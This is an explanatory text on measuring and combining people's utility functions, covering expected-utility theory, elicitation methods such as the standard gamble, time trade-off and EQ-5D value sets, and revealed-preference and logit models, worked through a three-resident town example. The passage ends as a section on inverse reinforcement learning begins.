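# Eliciting and aggregating the utility functions of a group of people

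## What is a utility function, and what would make one true?

A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome, so that of any two outcomes, the person prefers the one with the higher number. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will choose and to ask which policies would leave people better off. When a group has to make a single decision, someone has to find out what each member values and how strongly, and then combine the members' numbers into one ranking. The first step is called elicitation, which includes any procedure for estimating a person's utility function, and the second is called aggregation.

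Take a town of three residents, Ana, Ben and Cara, with money for one project. It can build a park, a clinic or a road, and the residents' utilities are these:

| | Park | Clinic | Road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Cara | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Ben and Cara agree about everything. Ana ranks the projects in the opposite order and, on these numbers, cares a good deal more. Comparing how much people care requires a common scale, so we stipulate for now that one unit stands for the same amount of benefit whoever receives it. The columns then add up to 20 for the park, 14 for the clinic and 10 for the road.

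No real town starts with such a table. Getting from three people to one decision takes four steps:

1. Measure: estimate each resident's utilities from what they say or do.
2. Correct: remove whatever errors the measurement introduced.
3. Compare: put the three sets of numbers on one scale.
4. Combine: apply a rule that turns them into one ranking.

All four depend on what the numbers mean, which is less obvious than the table makes it look.

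### Rankings and gaps

A utility function is built from a preference ordering, the ranking a person arrives at by comparing options two at a time. Ana ranks the park first, the clinic second and the road third. We can represent an ordering over a finite list of options with numbers if it is complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (someone who prefers the park to the clinic and the clinic to the road also prefers the park to the road). Numbers that represent only the ranking are called ordinal utilities. As ordinal utilities, Ana's 20, 8, 0 mean the same as 3, 2, 1 or 20, 15, 0.

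That becomes a problem when chance is involved. Suppose the council offers to toss a coin between the park and the road. If Ana's utilities for the park, clinic and road are 20, 8 and 0, the coin toss averages 10 and is better than the clinic. If they are 20, 15 and 0, the average is still 10, but the clinic is better. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether she should choose the coin toss or the clinic.

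Cardinal utilities also carry the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. The standard way to get at the gaps is to use lotteries, meaning options that give stated outcomes with stated probabilities. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested this in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern did so again in 1944. Offer Ana a choice between the clinic for certain and a lottery that gives the park with probability p and the road otherwise. If p is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and if it is close to 0 she takes the clinic. At p = 0.4 she is indifferent, so the clinic sits 40% of the way up from the road to the park, which is where 8 lies between 0 and 20. For Ben, whose favourite is the road, the clinic is worth a 60% chance of the road against a 40% chance of the park. (How to run such an interview with real people is a separate matter.)

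### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The lottery method assumes that people value a gamble at its expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified this assumption by deriving it from four conditions on preferences over lotteries.

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
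- Continuity: if one outcome lies between two others in the ranking, some lottery over the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: if the park is at least as good as the clinic, then a lottery giving the park with some probability and otherwise X is at least as good as the same lottery with the clinic in the park's place, whatever X is.

The theorem is that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

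We give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Continuity implies that the person finds each outcome in between exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. If we replace each prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, independence implies that the person finds the new lottery as good as the original. The new lottery can only end in the best or worst outcome, and its overall chance of the best equals the original lottery's expected utility. We assume here that people judge a lottery over lotteries by its final probabilities. Anyone who prefers the best outcome to the worst then wants that chance to be as high as possible.

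The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses doubts about each of these conditions. Completeness is hard to insist on when the options are very different, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone with circular preferences would pay a little for each trade round the circle and end up with the option they started with and less money. Continuity looks wrong to people who think they would accept no chance of death for ten dollars, but the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

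People demonstrably violate the independence condition. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the 1950s. In a version of it, a ticket is drawn from a hundred. The first choice is between an option that pays $2,400 whatever the ticket and one that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is identical except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing under either option, which leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500, even though the only change was to a payment common to both options. If u were a utility function for such a person, the first choice would require 0.34 u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and the second would require the reverse, so no such u exists. Whether these people are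 being irrational is still disputed. In practice, the lottery method can give different utilities for them depending on which lotteries the interviewer uses.

### Why Ana's 20 could as well be 67

Even for someone who meets all four conditions, the theorem doesn't fix the zero of the scale or the size of its unit. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 3 and add 7, the park gets 67, the clinic 31 and the road 7. Every lottery's expected utility also goes from EU to 3EU + 7, because the probabilities sum to one, so Ana's ranking of lotteries doesn't change. The functions u and 3u + 7 therefore represent the same preferences. The same is true of any au + b with a greater than zero, which is called a positive affine transformation of u. No other transformation works, because any function that represents Ana's preferences must put the clinic 40% of the way from the road to the park.

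Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The park is two and a half times as good as the clinic only on the first scale, because on the second the park is at 67 and the clinic at 31. The ratio between gaps is the same on both scales. For Ana, the step from clinic to park is one and a half times the step from road to clinic.

The theorem therefore doesn't support interpersonal comparisons, which are claims that one person gains more than another or is better off. Two people could rank everything identically, including every lottery, while the options run from torment to bliss for one and from bad to slightly less bad for the other. In the town example, dividing Ana's utilities by ten, to 2, 0.8 and 0, would leave all her choices unchanged. But the totals would become 2 for the park, 6.8 for the clinic and 10 for the road, moving the park from first place to last even though nobody's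 preferences had changed. The stipulated scale in the table above rules out this rescaling, but justifying such a scale would take further evidence or argument.

There is also an older dispute about whether the gaps between utilities measure strength of desire, even within one person. Ana's 40% might mean that the clinic is 40% of the way up in how much she wants it, or that she wants the clinic exactly half as much as the park and enjoys a gamble. Her choices between lotteries are consistent with both. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing the von Neumann–Morgenstern function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and that the economist Kenneth Arrow thought cardinal utility under certainty meaningless. Quiggin counters with the decision theorist Peter Wakker's observation that game theorists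 routinely use the same function as a unit of exchange between players, which is just as open to dispute as using it to measure welfare. The sceptics' position therefore has wider consequences than they may have wanted, but that doesn't show they were wrong. Anyone who adds up utilities measured from lotteries is assuming that attitudes to risk and strength of desire are the same thing.

### True to what?

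A utility function represents preferences with numbers, and a preference could be several things. On the revealed-preference view, popular among economists, a preference is a choice or a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. Whether an estimate of someone's utility function is right depends on what the function is supposed to describe, and there are at least four candidates.

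One possible standard for whether a utility function is true is what the person actually chooses. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call the weight an outcome carries in decisions its decision utility. The great advantage of this standard is that other people can observe choices. To show its weakness, *Back to Bentham?* gives the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and a utility function built from his choices assigns both the same utility.

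Another candidate is what the person would choose if informed and free of error. The man would use the other toaster if he knew about the shock. The economist John Harsanyi made this distinction between actual and informed preferences central to his account of welfare, and his *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* uses drug addiction as a case for it. But informed preferences are hypothetical. Nobody can watch a person choose with all the relevant facts and no lapses, so the investigator needs a theory of what counts as a lapse.

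Or the target might be how the person's life feels to them, which is roughly what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility in the eighteenth century. Kahneman and colleagues argue that researchers can measure this experienced utility by asking people how they feel moment by moment. Researchers still have to choose between momentary and remembered feelings, because the two can differ. Patients undergoing a colonoscopy in Toronto reported their discomfort every minute and rated the whole procedure later. The later ratings correlated with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments (0.67), but hardly at all with the procedure's length (0.03). In another trial, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half of 682 patients. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients milder than what came before, and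 the patients who got it remembered the procedure as less bad.

People's forecasts of their own feelings are also unreliable. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, point out that people underestimate how far they will get used to a change and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to. Asking Ben about the road draws his attention to it, so he may exaggerate its importance. If he'll barely notice it after a year, his 5 may accurately record what he wants but poorly predict what he will feel.

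The last candidate is what the person judges good on reflection. This differs from informed choice because someone can know every relevant fact, judge one option better, and choose the other. It also differs from feeling because people care about things they never experience. Ana could think the clinic is best for the town but expect to enjoy the park more.

Some philosophers and economists think the items on this list reduce to one. Harsanyi corrects actual preferences because some are mistaken. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that applying this reason consistently means replacing even informed preferences with happiness, since informed people may still give too little weight to their future welfare. The argument works if an informed wish that doesn't serve happiness is always a mistake. Someone who knowingly prefers an unwelcome truth to a comfortable illusion will probably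 disagree. Kahneman and colleagues are more cautious and limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already been made that experience is what counts.

### A smoker who wants to stop

A smoker may buy a pack every morning and tell her friends that she wants to stop. Eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit, according to *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, the NBER's 2002 summary of work by the economists Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan.

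Going by her choices, smoking has the higher utility. What she would choose without error depends on why she smokes. Models of rational addiction describe a perfectly forward-looking smoker who has already counted the future harm, so there is no error to remove. In time-inconsistent models, her choice this morning conflicts with her plans for next month, and she would stop smoking if that conflict were removed. Nikaj, Callison and Zhao (2018) explain in *Do Cigarette Taxes and Smoke-Free Air Laws Affect Subjective Well-Being?* that the two kinds of model predict opposite effects of a cigarette tax. The tax harms the rational smoker but helps the time-inconsistent one by giving her a form of self-control. We can't tell from her purchases which model describes her, because, as Gruber observes in the published version of *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier*, people smoke less after a tax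 rise whether or not it makes them better off.

Gruber and Mullainathan therefore matched cigarette taxes to American and Canadian surveys in which people reported how happy they were. They compared likely smokers with everyone else to cancel out influences on happiness that both groups shared. In both countries, higher taxes made the likely smokers happier. They conclude that the time-inconsistent model fits better and that higher taxes improve welfare. But the evidence is an average over people who probably smoke, so it doesn't show whether this particular smoker would gain. Inferring that she would be better off because she would be happier also assumes that happiness is the target. Her considered judgement might instead rest on not wanting her children to see her smoke, and she could hold to it even if quitting made her unhappy for years.

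An elicitation bias is a systematic gap between the utility a procedure produces and the utility it was meant to measure, so "bias" has no meaning until someone names a target. Suppose a study of the smoker's purchases puts smoking 2 units above stopping, but on reflection she would put it 6 units below on the same scale. The study has no error if it was meant to measure what she chooses, but if it was meant to measure what she judges good, it is off by 8 units and has the wrong sign. No improvement in the purchase data would reveal that error.

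The figures for Ana, Ben and Cara avoid the difficulty only because they are true by stipulation, whatever the target. An interviewer without the table would have to choose a target before asking the townspeople anything.

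## How can a utility function be measured by asking?

Suppose the town's interviewer wants to measure decision utility, the weight each project carries in a resident's choices. The obvious approach is to ask the residents. Economists call a preference given in answer to a question a stated preference. The methods for collecting stated preferences differ mainly in what the person adjusts, which can be a rating, a sum of money, a probability or a number of years. In each case the interviewer wants an equation that contains the unknown utility.

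### Ratings, gambles and years of life

In direct scaling, the interviewer tells Ana to score her worst project 0 and her best 100, then asks her to score the clinic. If she answers 50, the interviewer records u(clinic) = 50/100. This takes seconds, but because it involves no gambles, nothing in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the score to her choices between lotteries. Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that even a perfect maximiser of expected utility could give ratings that are some increasing transformation of her utilities. Ana could therefore rate the clinic at 50 and be indifferent between it and a 40% chance of the park.

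Ana's 40% came from the probability-equivalent method, in which the interviewer varies the chance p of the best outcome until the person is indifferent between the lottery and getting the middle outcome for certain. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the middle outcome has utility p. Health researchers call this the standard gamble. They ask patients to choose between living with an illness and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills them. A patient who would accept the treatment only if its chance of success were above 85% gives the illness a utility of 0.85, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

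The certainty-equivalent method fixes the lottery and varies the sure outcome. If someone is indifferent between $2,500 and an even chance of $10,000 or nothing, then u(2,500) = 0.5 × u(10,000) + 0.5 × u(0) = 0.5. The interviewer can then find the sum that matches an even chance of $2,500 or nothing, which has a utility of 0.25, and the sum that matches an even chance of $10,000 or $2,500, which has a utility of 0.75. The method only works for outcomes that come in fine gradations, such as money. The town has no project a little better than the clinic and a little worse than the park, so the interviewer would have to add something adjustable, like a cash payment, or go back to varying probabilities.

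Health researchers often vary time instead of risk. In the time trade-off, the person compares ten years in a given state of health, followed by death, with a shorter time t in full health. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a British study of a rare skin disease, describes the usual procedure, in which the interviewer moves t up and down until the person is indifferent and takes t/10 as the utility of the state. For example, someone who is indifferent at seven years gives the state a utility of 0.7.

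No value of t makes the person indifferent if they consider the state worse than death, because they would rather die at once than live in it for ten years. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard fix, which adds ten healthy years at the start. The person now compares t healthy years with ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state. Indifference means t = 10 + 10u, so u = (t − 10)/10. Someone who would give up all twenty years to avoid the state gives it −1, the lowest value the question can record.

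Dividing by ten assumes that every healthy year adds the same utility. Suppose instead that a person values t healthy years at √t, and that a state of health multiplies this value by its quality. If they are indifferent between five healthy years and ten years in the state, its quality is √5/√10, or about 0.71, but dividing by ten gives 0.5.

### When a probability of 0.5 counts as 0.42

The two lottery methods assume that a probability of 0.5 carries a weight of 0.5 in the person's decision, but most studies find otherwise. People tend to overweight probabilities below about one in three and underweight those above it, according to *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, 2008).

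Suppose a person has the utility function u(x) = √x and treats a probability of 0.5 as 0.42. The utility of 10,000 is 100, so an even gamble on 0 or 10,000 is worth 0.42 × 100 = 42 units to them, the same as a sure 42² = 1,764. Without the distortion, the equivalent sure amount would be 50² = 2,500. An interviewer who doesn't know about the distortion gives 1,764 a utility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, when its actual utility is 0.42. The estimated curve therefore bends more than √x does, and the person seems to get less out of additional money than they really do.

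The probability-equivalent method is biased in the same direction. For this person 2,500 has a utility of 0.5, but they won't give it up for an even chance of 10,000, because they weight that chance at only 0.42. They require a higher probability, which the interviewer records as the utility of 2,500.

Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method gets round this by comparing gambles with other gambles. The interviewer chooses two reference outcomes, r and a larger one R, and a starting amount x₀. One gamble pays x₀ with probability p and otherwise R. The other pays x₁ with probability p and otherwise r, and the person says how large x₁ must be to make them indifferent. If they give the probability p a weight of w, their answer yields

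w u(x₁) + (1 − w) u(r) = w u(x₀) + (1 − w) u(R),

and therefore

u(x₁) − u(x₀) = [(1 − w)/w] × [u(R) − u(r)].

The interviewer then replaces x₀ with x₁ and asks for a new amount, x₂. The right-hand side is the same as before, so u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀). Each repetition adds another amount with the same utility spacing, and the interviewer doesn't need to know w.

For the person whose utility is √x, let the reference outcomes be 0 and 100, the starting amount 400 and the probability 0.5. Without probability distortion, each step is worth √100 − √0 = 10 units of utility. Utility rises from 20 to 30 to 40, so the answers are 900 and 1,600. If the person instead gives the larger prize a weight of 0.42 and the smaller prize the remaining 0.58, each step is worth 10 × 0.58/0.42, or about 13.8 units. The answers become about 1,143 and 2,268, but the first is still halfway in utility between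 400 and the second, as the interviewer infers.

The derivation works only if w stays the same across questions. In the theories that best describe how people distort probabilities, the weight depends on whether an outcome is the better or the worse one in its gamble, so the starting amount of 400 must be above both reference outcomes. The probability p needn't be a known number. The gamble can instead depend on an event such as "the operation succeeds", provided that the person's estimate of its chance doesn't change during the interview.

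### Years of life and sums of money

Wakker and Deneffe first tried the method on 54 students and medical residents. They asked them to imagine symptoms that could come from either of two diseases, and to choose between two operations without knowing which disease they had. Under the first disease, the common operation gave five years of life and the new one gave two. Under the second disease, the common operation gave six years, and the participants filled in how many years the new one would have to give before they were indifferent. Their answer replaced the six in the next question, and so on through four rounds. The participants then answered certainty-equivalent questions over the same range, and 20 of them also answered probability-equivalent questions. After excluding people with incomplete or inconsistent answers, and four who ran out of years, Wakker and Deneffe had 41 left. The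 averages were these:

| Utility according to the tradeoff method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years, tradeoff method | 11.3 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Years, certainty-equivalent method | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.4 |
| Utility of the tradeoff years, probability-equivalent method | 0.535 | 0.698 | 0.875 |

If the participants had maximised expected utility, the second row would match the first, and the last row would read 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Neither happened, and the probability-equivalent answers were far off. The steps between the tradeoff answers also widened, from 5.3 years for the first to 8.4 for the last, so later years added less utility than earlier ones. This is evidence against the time trade-off formula's assumption that each year adds the same utility, although the experiment started at six years and the formula mostly concerns shorter periods.

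In the second experiment, 42 finance researchers and economics students chose between investments whose returns depended on who won a foreign election. The probability-equivalent answers were again too high, at 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793. But the certainty-equivalent answers didn't differ significantly from the tradeoff ones.

Utility curved about equally for life-years and for money when measured by the tradeoff method. The other two methods made people look considerably more averse to risk when their lives were at stake. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that this extra caution comes from how people treat probabilities and sure things, not from unusual curvature in the utility of life-years. Their conclusion fits the data and the theory, but they had no independent measure of the participants' utilities to check it against. Everyone also answered the tradeoff questions first, and all the stakes were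 imaginary.

The method has practical drawbacks too. Sixteen of 81 participants added the same amount each time, which makes utility look like a straight line whatever its true shape. Each answer feeds into the next question, so errors accumulate. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the ninth value is three times that in the first. Abdellaoui and colleagues also note that the method can measure utility for gains or for losses, but can't put the two on one scale without further assumptions.

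### Outcomes with several parts

A clinic can be near or far, open all week or two mornings, cheap or expensive to run. Five features with five levels each make 3,125 possible clinics, and no interviewer can ask about all of them. Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), builds the utility of the whole out of its parts. The simplest form is additive:

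u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ).

Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of a feature to 1 at its best, and the weights k add up to 1. The interviewer can measure each uᵢ with the methods above while holding the other features fixed. To find a feature's weight, she asks the person to compare a clinic that has that feature at its best level and all others at their worst with a gamble between the best possible clinic and the worst possible one. The weight is the probability of getting the best clinic that makes the person indifferent between the two options.

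Suppose only opening hours and distance matter, and a resident's answers are 0.5 for long hours and 0.3 for a short distance. These add up to 0.8 rather than 1, so the additive form can't hold. If the resident's preferences between gambles on one feature never depend on the level of the other, the utility function must be u = 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂. The last term is the extra value of having both, since a short walk is worth more if the clinic is open when you arrive.

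Discrete choice experiments estimate weights from choices between whole options. For example, a person might choose between a clinic with longer hours and one closer to home. Each choice shows only which option has the higher utility for that person, so researchers collect thousands of choices over carefully designed pairs. They then fit a logit model, in which the chance of choosing an option rises with its advantage in utility.

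Health economists use these methods on whole countries. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire describes a person's health on five dimensions (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression), each at one of five levels, which makes 3,125 combinations. A national value set is a formula that gives every combination a utility. Multiplying that utility by years of life gives quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which many health systems use to compare the benefits of treatments.

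*The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* (Yusuf, Ardo and colleagues, 2026) produced the country's first value set. Between August and December 2024, interviewers questioned adults in 12 Nigerian states, using quotas for age, sex and education, and obtained 1,197 usable interviews. Each respondent valued ten health states by time trade-off and then chose the better health state in each of twelve pairs. Across the sample, the time trade-off questions covered 86 health states and the choices covered 240 pairs. Choices between two health states don't show how far either is from death, so the time trade-off answers are needed to fix the scale.

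The researchers estimated 34 models and preferred one that combined both kinds of answer. It starts from 1 for full health and subtracts an amount for each problem. Take someone with slight problems walking, moderate problems with self-care, severe problems with usual activities, extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression. Their utility is

1 − 0.009 − 0.028 − 0.084 − 0.188 − 0.479 − 0.365 = −0.153,

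where the 0.009 applies to anyone short of full health. The negative result means that the formula ranks this state below death. Extreme pain costs the most of any single problem, and the worst state of all comes out at −0.733.

The formula has no interaction terms, so extreme pain lowers utility by 0.479 whether or not the person can walk. Rowen and colleagues justify this simplification in their protocol for a British value set by saying that they know of no evidence that interactions are needed, and that estimating all of them would require an unmanageable number of health states. The choice of data can also change the estimates a lot. For Nigerians, the estimated loss from moderate pain was 0.059 using the time trade-off answers alone and 0.115 after adding the paired choices, although the combined model predicted the average time trade-off values slightly less well.

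Britain stopped using choice data to value health states. In *Valuing health-related quality of life*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) combined 996 people's answers to time trade-off and choice questions into a value set for England. Independent reviewers criticised both the data and the combined model, and the team working on a replacement dropped the choice questions. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) is based on time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults, who between them valued 102 health states.

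*EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) scored the same 7,169 survey respondents with both value sets. The overall averages were nearly identical, at 0.891 with the new set and 0.885 with the old. But among people who described their own health as very bad, the average was 0.243 with the new set and 0.313 with the old. The worst possible state scores −0.567 on the new set and −0.285 on the old.

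NICE, the body that assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service in England, has required the new set in its standard analyses for adults since 27 August 2026. It previously used values from the 1990s for an older, three-level version of the questionnaire. Researchers at the University of Sheffield recalculated 39 of NICE's past appraisals to see what the switch would have changed. According to ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), the QALYs gained from cancer treatments rose by 12.5% on average, while those gained from non-cancer treatments that improve quality of life without extending life fell by 37.5%.

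### Choosing the next question

The Nigerian respondents each answered a block of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Adaptive elicitation instead chooses each question based on the answers so far. Suppose an interviewer knows how Ana ranks the three projects, but not where the clinic lies between the road at 0 and the park at 1. If every position is equally likely, the most informative first question is whether she would prefer an even chance of the park or the road to the certainty of the clinic, because its answer is the hardest to predict. She would, so the clinic is below 0.5. She then refuses a 25% chance of the park, refuses 37.5% and accepts 43.75%. After four answers, the interviewer knows that the clinic lies between 0.375 and 0.4375.

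More generally, the interviewer assigns a probability to each utility function the person might have, then asks the question with the highest expected information, meaning the average reduction in uncertainty from its answer. If people sometimes answer carelessly, an answer shifts these probabilities without ruling out any utility function.

Minimax regret is a way to reach a good decision without a precise estimate. Suppose the council must choose for Ana between the clinic for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the park and a 30% chance of the road. Before any questions, the clinic's utility could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the lottery could be worse for her than the clinic by at most 0.3, and the clinic could be worse than the lottery by at most 0.7. These worst-case losses are the regrets, and the rule is to choose the option with the smaller one, which is the lottery. The interviewer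 then looks for the question that would reduce the regret most. Once Ana has accepted the even chance, the clinic's utility can't be more than 0.5, so the lottery is certainly better and the interview can stop, whereas an interviewer who chose questions by expected information would have continued.

With several attributes and an additive utility function, each comparison rules out some of the possible weights, and a good question rules out about half. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used such comparisons to find out what people want from the American system for allocating donor hearts. Participants compared the overall results of policies, including deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity, whereas earlier studies had mostly asked which of two patients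 should come first. The method took about 40 comparisons per person.

The researchers assumed linear utility because the general problem is intractable. They proved that if two people's utility functions can take any shape in which more of a good thing is never worse, finding the outcome with the highest total utility can require information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They then averaged the participants' utility functions and optimised an allocation policy for the result. The policy achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current rules. Because the elicited function was also used to score the policies, these figures show how well the optimisation worked but don't show whether forty comparisons captured what the participants valued.

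Participants could also explain their choices in words, and the researchers gave these explanations to language models. None of the models predicted the choices better than the linear function did.

Language models can also run the interview. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults for about an hour each, with ten open questions and three to five follow-ups tailored to the answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas that set one value or obligation against another. A second model, GPT-5, read each transcript and predicted the person's answers. It scored 0.400 with the transcript and 0.392 with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer scored 0.407. Among the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, the tailored follow-ups gave no reliable advantage over the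 fixed ones (0.402 against 0.394).

A stronger model reading the same transcripts probably wouldn't have done much better. Another language model audited the errors on the multiple-choice dilemmas and found that for 85% of them, the transcript contained nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The same interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not the policies people use to make decisions. However, the core questions were designed to get participants to tell stories about their lives, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that asks people directly how they would trade one value against another.

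Another option is to have a language model translate what a person has said into numbers. If it estimates that someone would pay $50 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that a payment of $30 would make them indifferent to swapping the two. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models for this kind of consistency in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce their answers.

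## How can a utility function be inferred from behaviour?

An observer can estimate a person's utility function from what the person does, without asking them any questions. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone. If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, Samuelson inferred that they prefer the one they bought.

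### Rides and swims

Suppose Cara spends $10 a week on bus rides and swims, and more of either is always better for her. In January a ride costs $1 and a swim costs $2, and she buys 2 rides and 4 swims. In February the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 rides and 2 swims. The February bundle would have cost only $8 in January, leaving her $2 to buy more, so her January choice implies that she prefers the January bundle. But the January bundle would also have cost $8 in February, so her February choice implies the opposite preference, and no utility function fits both choices.

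Purchases can also contradict each other through a longer cycle, revealing A to be at least as good as B, B as C, and C as A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids any such cycle in which at least one rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the one the person bought instead. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best the person could afford.

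The theorem comes with a way to find the utilities. For each purchase i we look for a utility uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, which stands for the value of an extra dollar at the time, such that for every pair of purchases

uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ × (cost of bundle i at prices j − cost of bundle j at prices j).

The utility of bundle i can exceed that of bundle j by at most the value of the extra dollars needed to buy i instead when the person bought j. Cara's purchases therefore require u(Feb) − u(Jan) ≤ −2λ(Jan) and u(Jan) − u(Feb) ≤ −2λ(Feb). Adding these inequalities gives 0 on the left and a negative number on the right, which is impossible.

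Suppose she had instead bought 4 rides and 3 swims in January, and 3 rides and 4 swims in February. Each bundle would have cost $11 at the other month's prices, so she never chose one when she could have afforded the other. The inequalities now have solutions in which the January bundle is better than the February bundle, worse, or equally good. She passes the test, but we still don't know which bundle she likes more.

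Passing the test shows that a person's purchases could have come from maximising some unchanging utility function, not that they did. If prices stay fixed and only income changes, anyone who spends the whole budget will pass, even someone who shops at random. The resulting numbers are also ordinal, and they describe only decision utility, so the man with amnesia and two toasters would pass.

Failing the test doesn't show that someone is irrational, either. Cara's choices may have changed because she hurt her shoulder at the end of January. To apply the test, an observer must also know what else the person could have chosen. If Ana buys an orange, she may have rejected an apple, or the shop may have run out of apples. The town's council can't watch anyone buy a park, so it would have to look at related behaviour, such as how often Ana drives to the park in the next town. It would then need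 to know what else she could have done with the afternoon.

### Choosing A 73% of the time

People often choose differently when they face the same options twice. Random utility models allow for this, unlike Afriat's test. In these models, each option has a fixed utility plus a random amount that changes from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The random amount can represent a passing mood or any other influence on the choice that the observer can't see.

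The most widely used version is the logit model, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options at a time:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

It follows from assuming that the random amounts are independent and have a particular distribution, known as the Gumbel distribution. To infer utilities we run the formula backwards:

u(A) − u(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)].

If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, the utility gap between A and B is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A gap of 0 corresponds to 50%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Gaps add up, so we can test the model. If the person also chooses B over C 73% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 2, so they should choose A over C about 88% of the time. AI developers use the same model to learn from people's comparisons of a system's answers.

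The formula seems to produce cardinal utilities from nothing but choices. What it measures is how consistently someone chooses, though, and that depends on two things. A fuller version of the model is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(A) − u(B))),

where β is high for someone whose choices follow their utilities closely and low for someone whose choices are noisy. Choosing A 73% of the time means that β times the gap is 1. The gap could be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1, and no number of further choices between A and B will separate them.

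For one person with a constant β, this only changes the unit of the scale. Across people it matters a great deal. Ana's utilities for the park, clinic and road are 20, 8 and 0, and Ben's and Cara's are 0, 3 and 5. Suppose Ana is distractible, with β = 1/12, while Ben and Cara have β = 1/2. Ana then chooses the park over the clinic 73% of the time, and Ben chooses the road over the clinic 73% of the time, so an observer who sets β to 1 for everybody would credit both with a gap of 1. Ana's real gap is 12 and Ben's is 2. The estimates for the whole town are these, with each person's worst project at 0:

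| | Park | Clinic | Road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Cara | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5 |

The true totals were 20, 14 and 10. The observer ranks the options correctly for every resident, and correctly places the clinic 40% of the way up Ana's scale and 60% of the way up Ben's and Cara's. But the observer's ranking for the town is reversed because Ana pays less attention.

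### Inverse reinforcement learning

Much of what people do is a step towards something else, rather than a single choice from a menu. Someone who walks twenty minutes to a bus stop probably doesn't care about the walk itself. To work out what they do care about, we have to look at where the bus goes.

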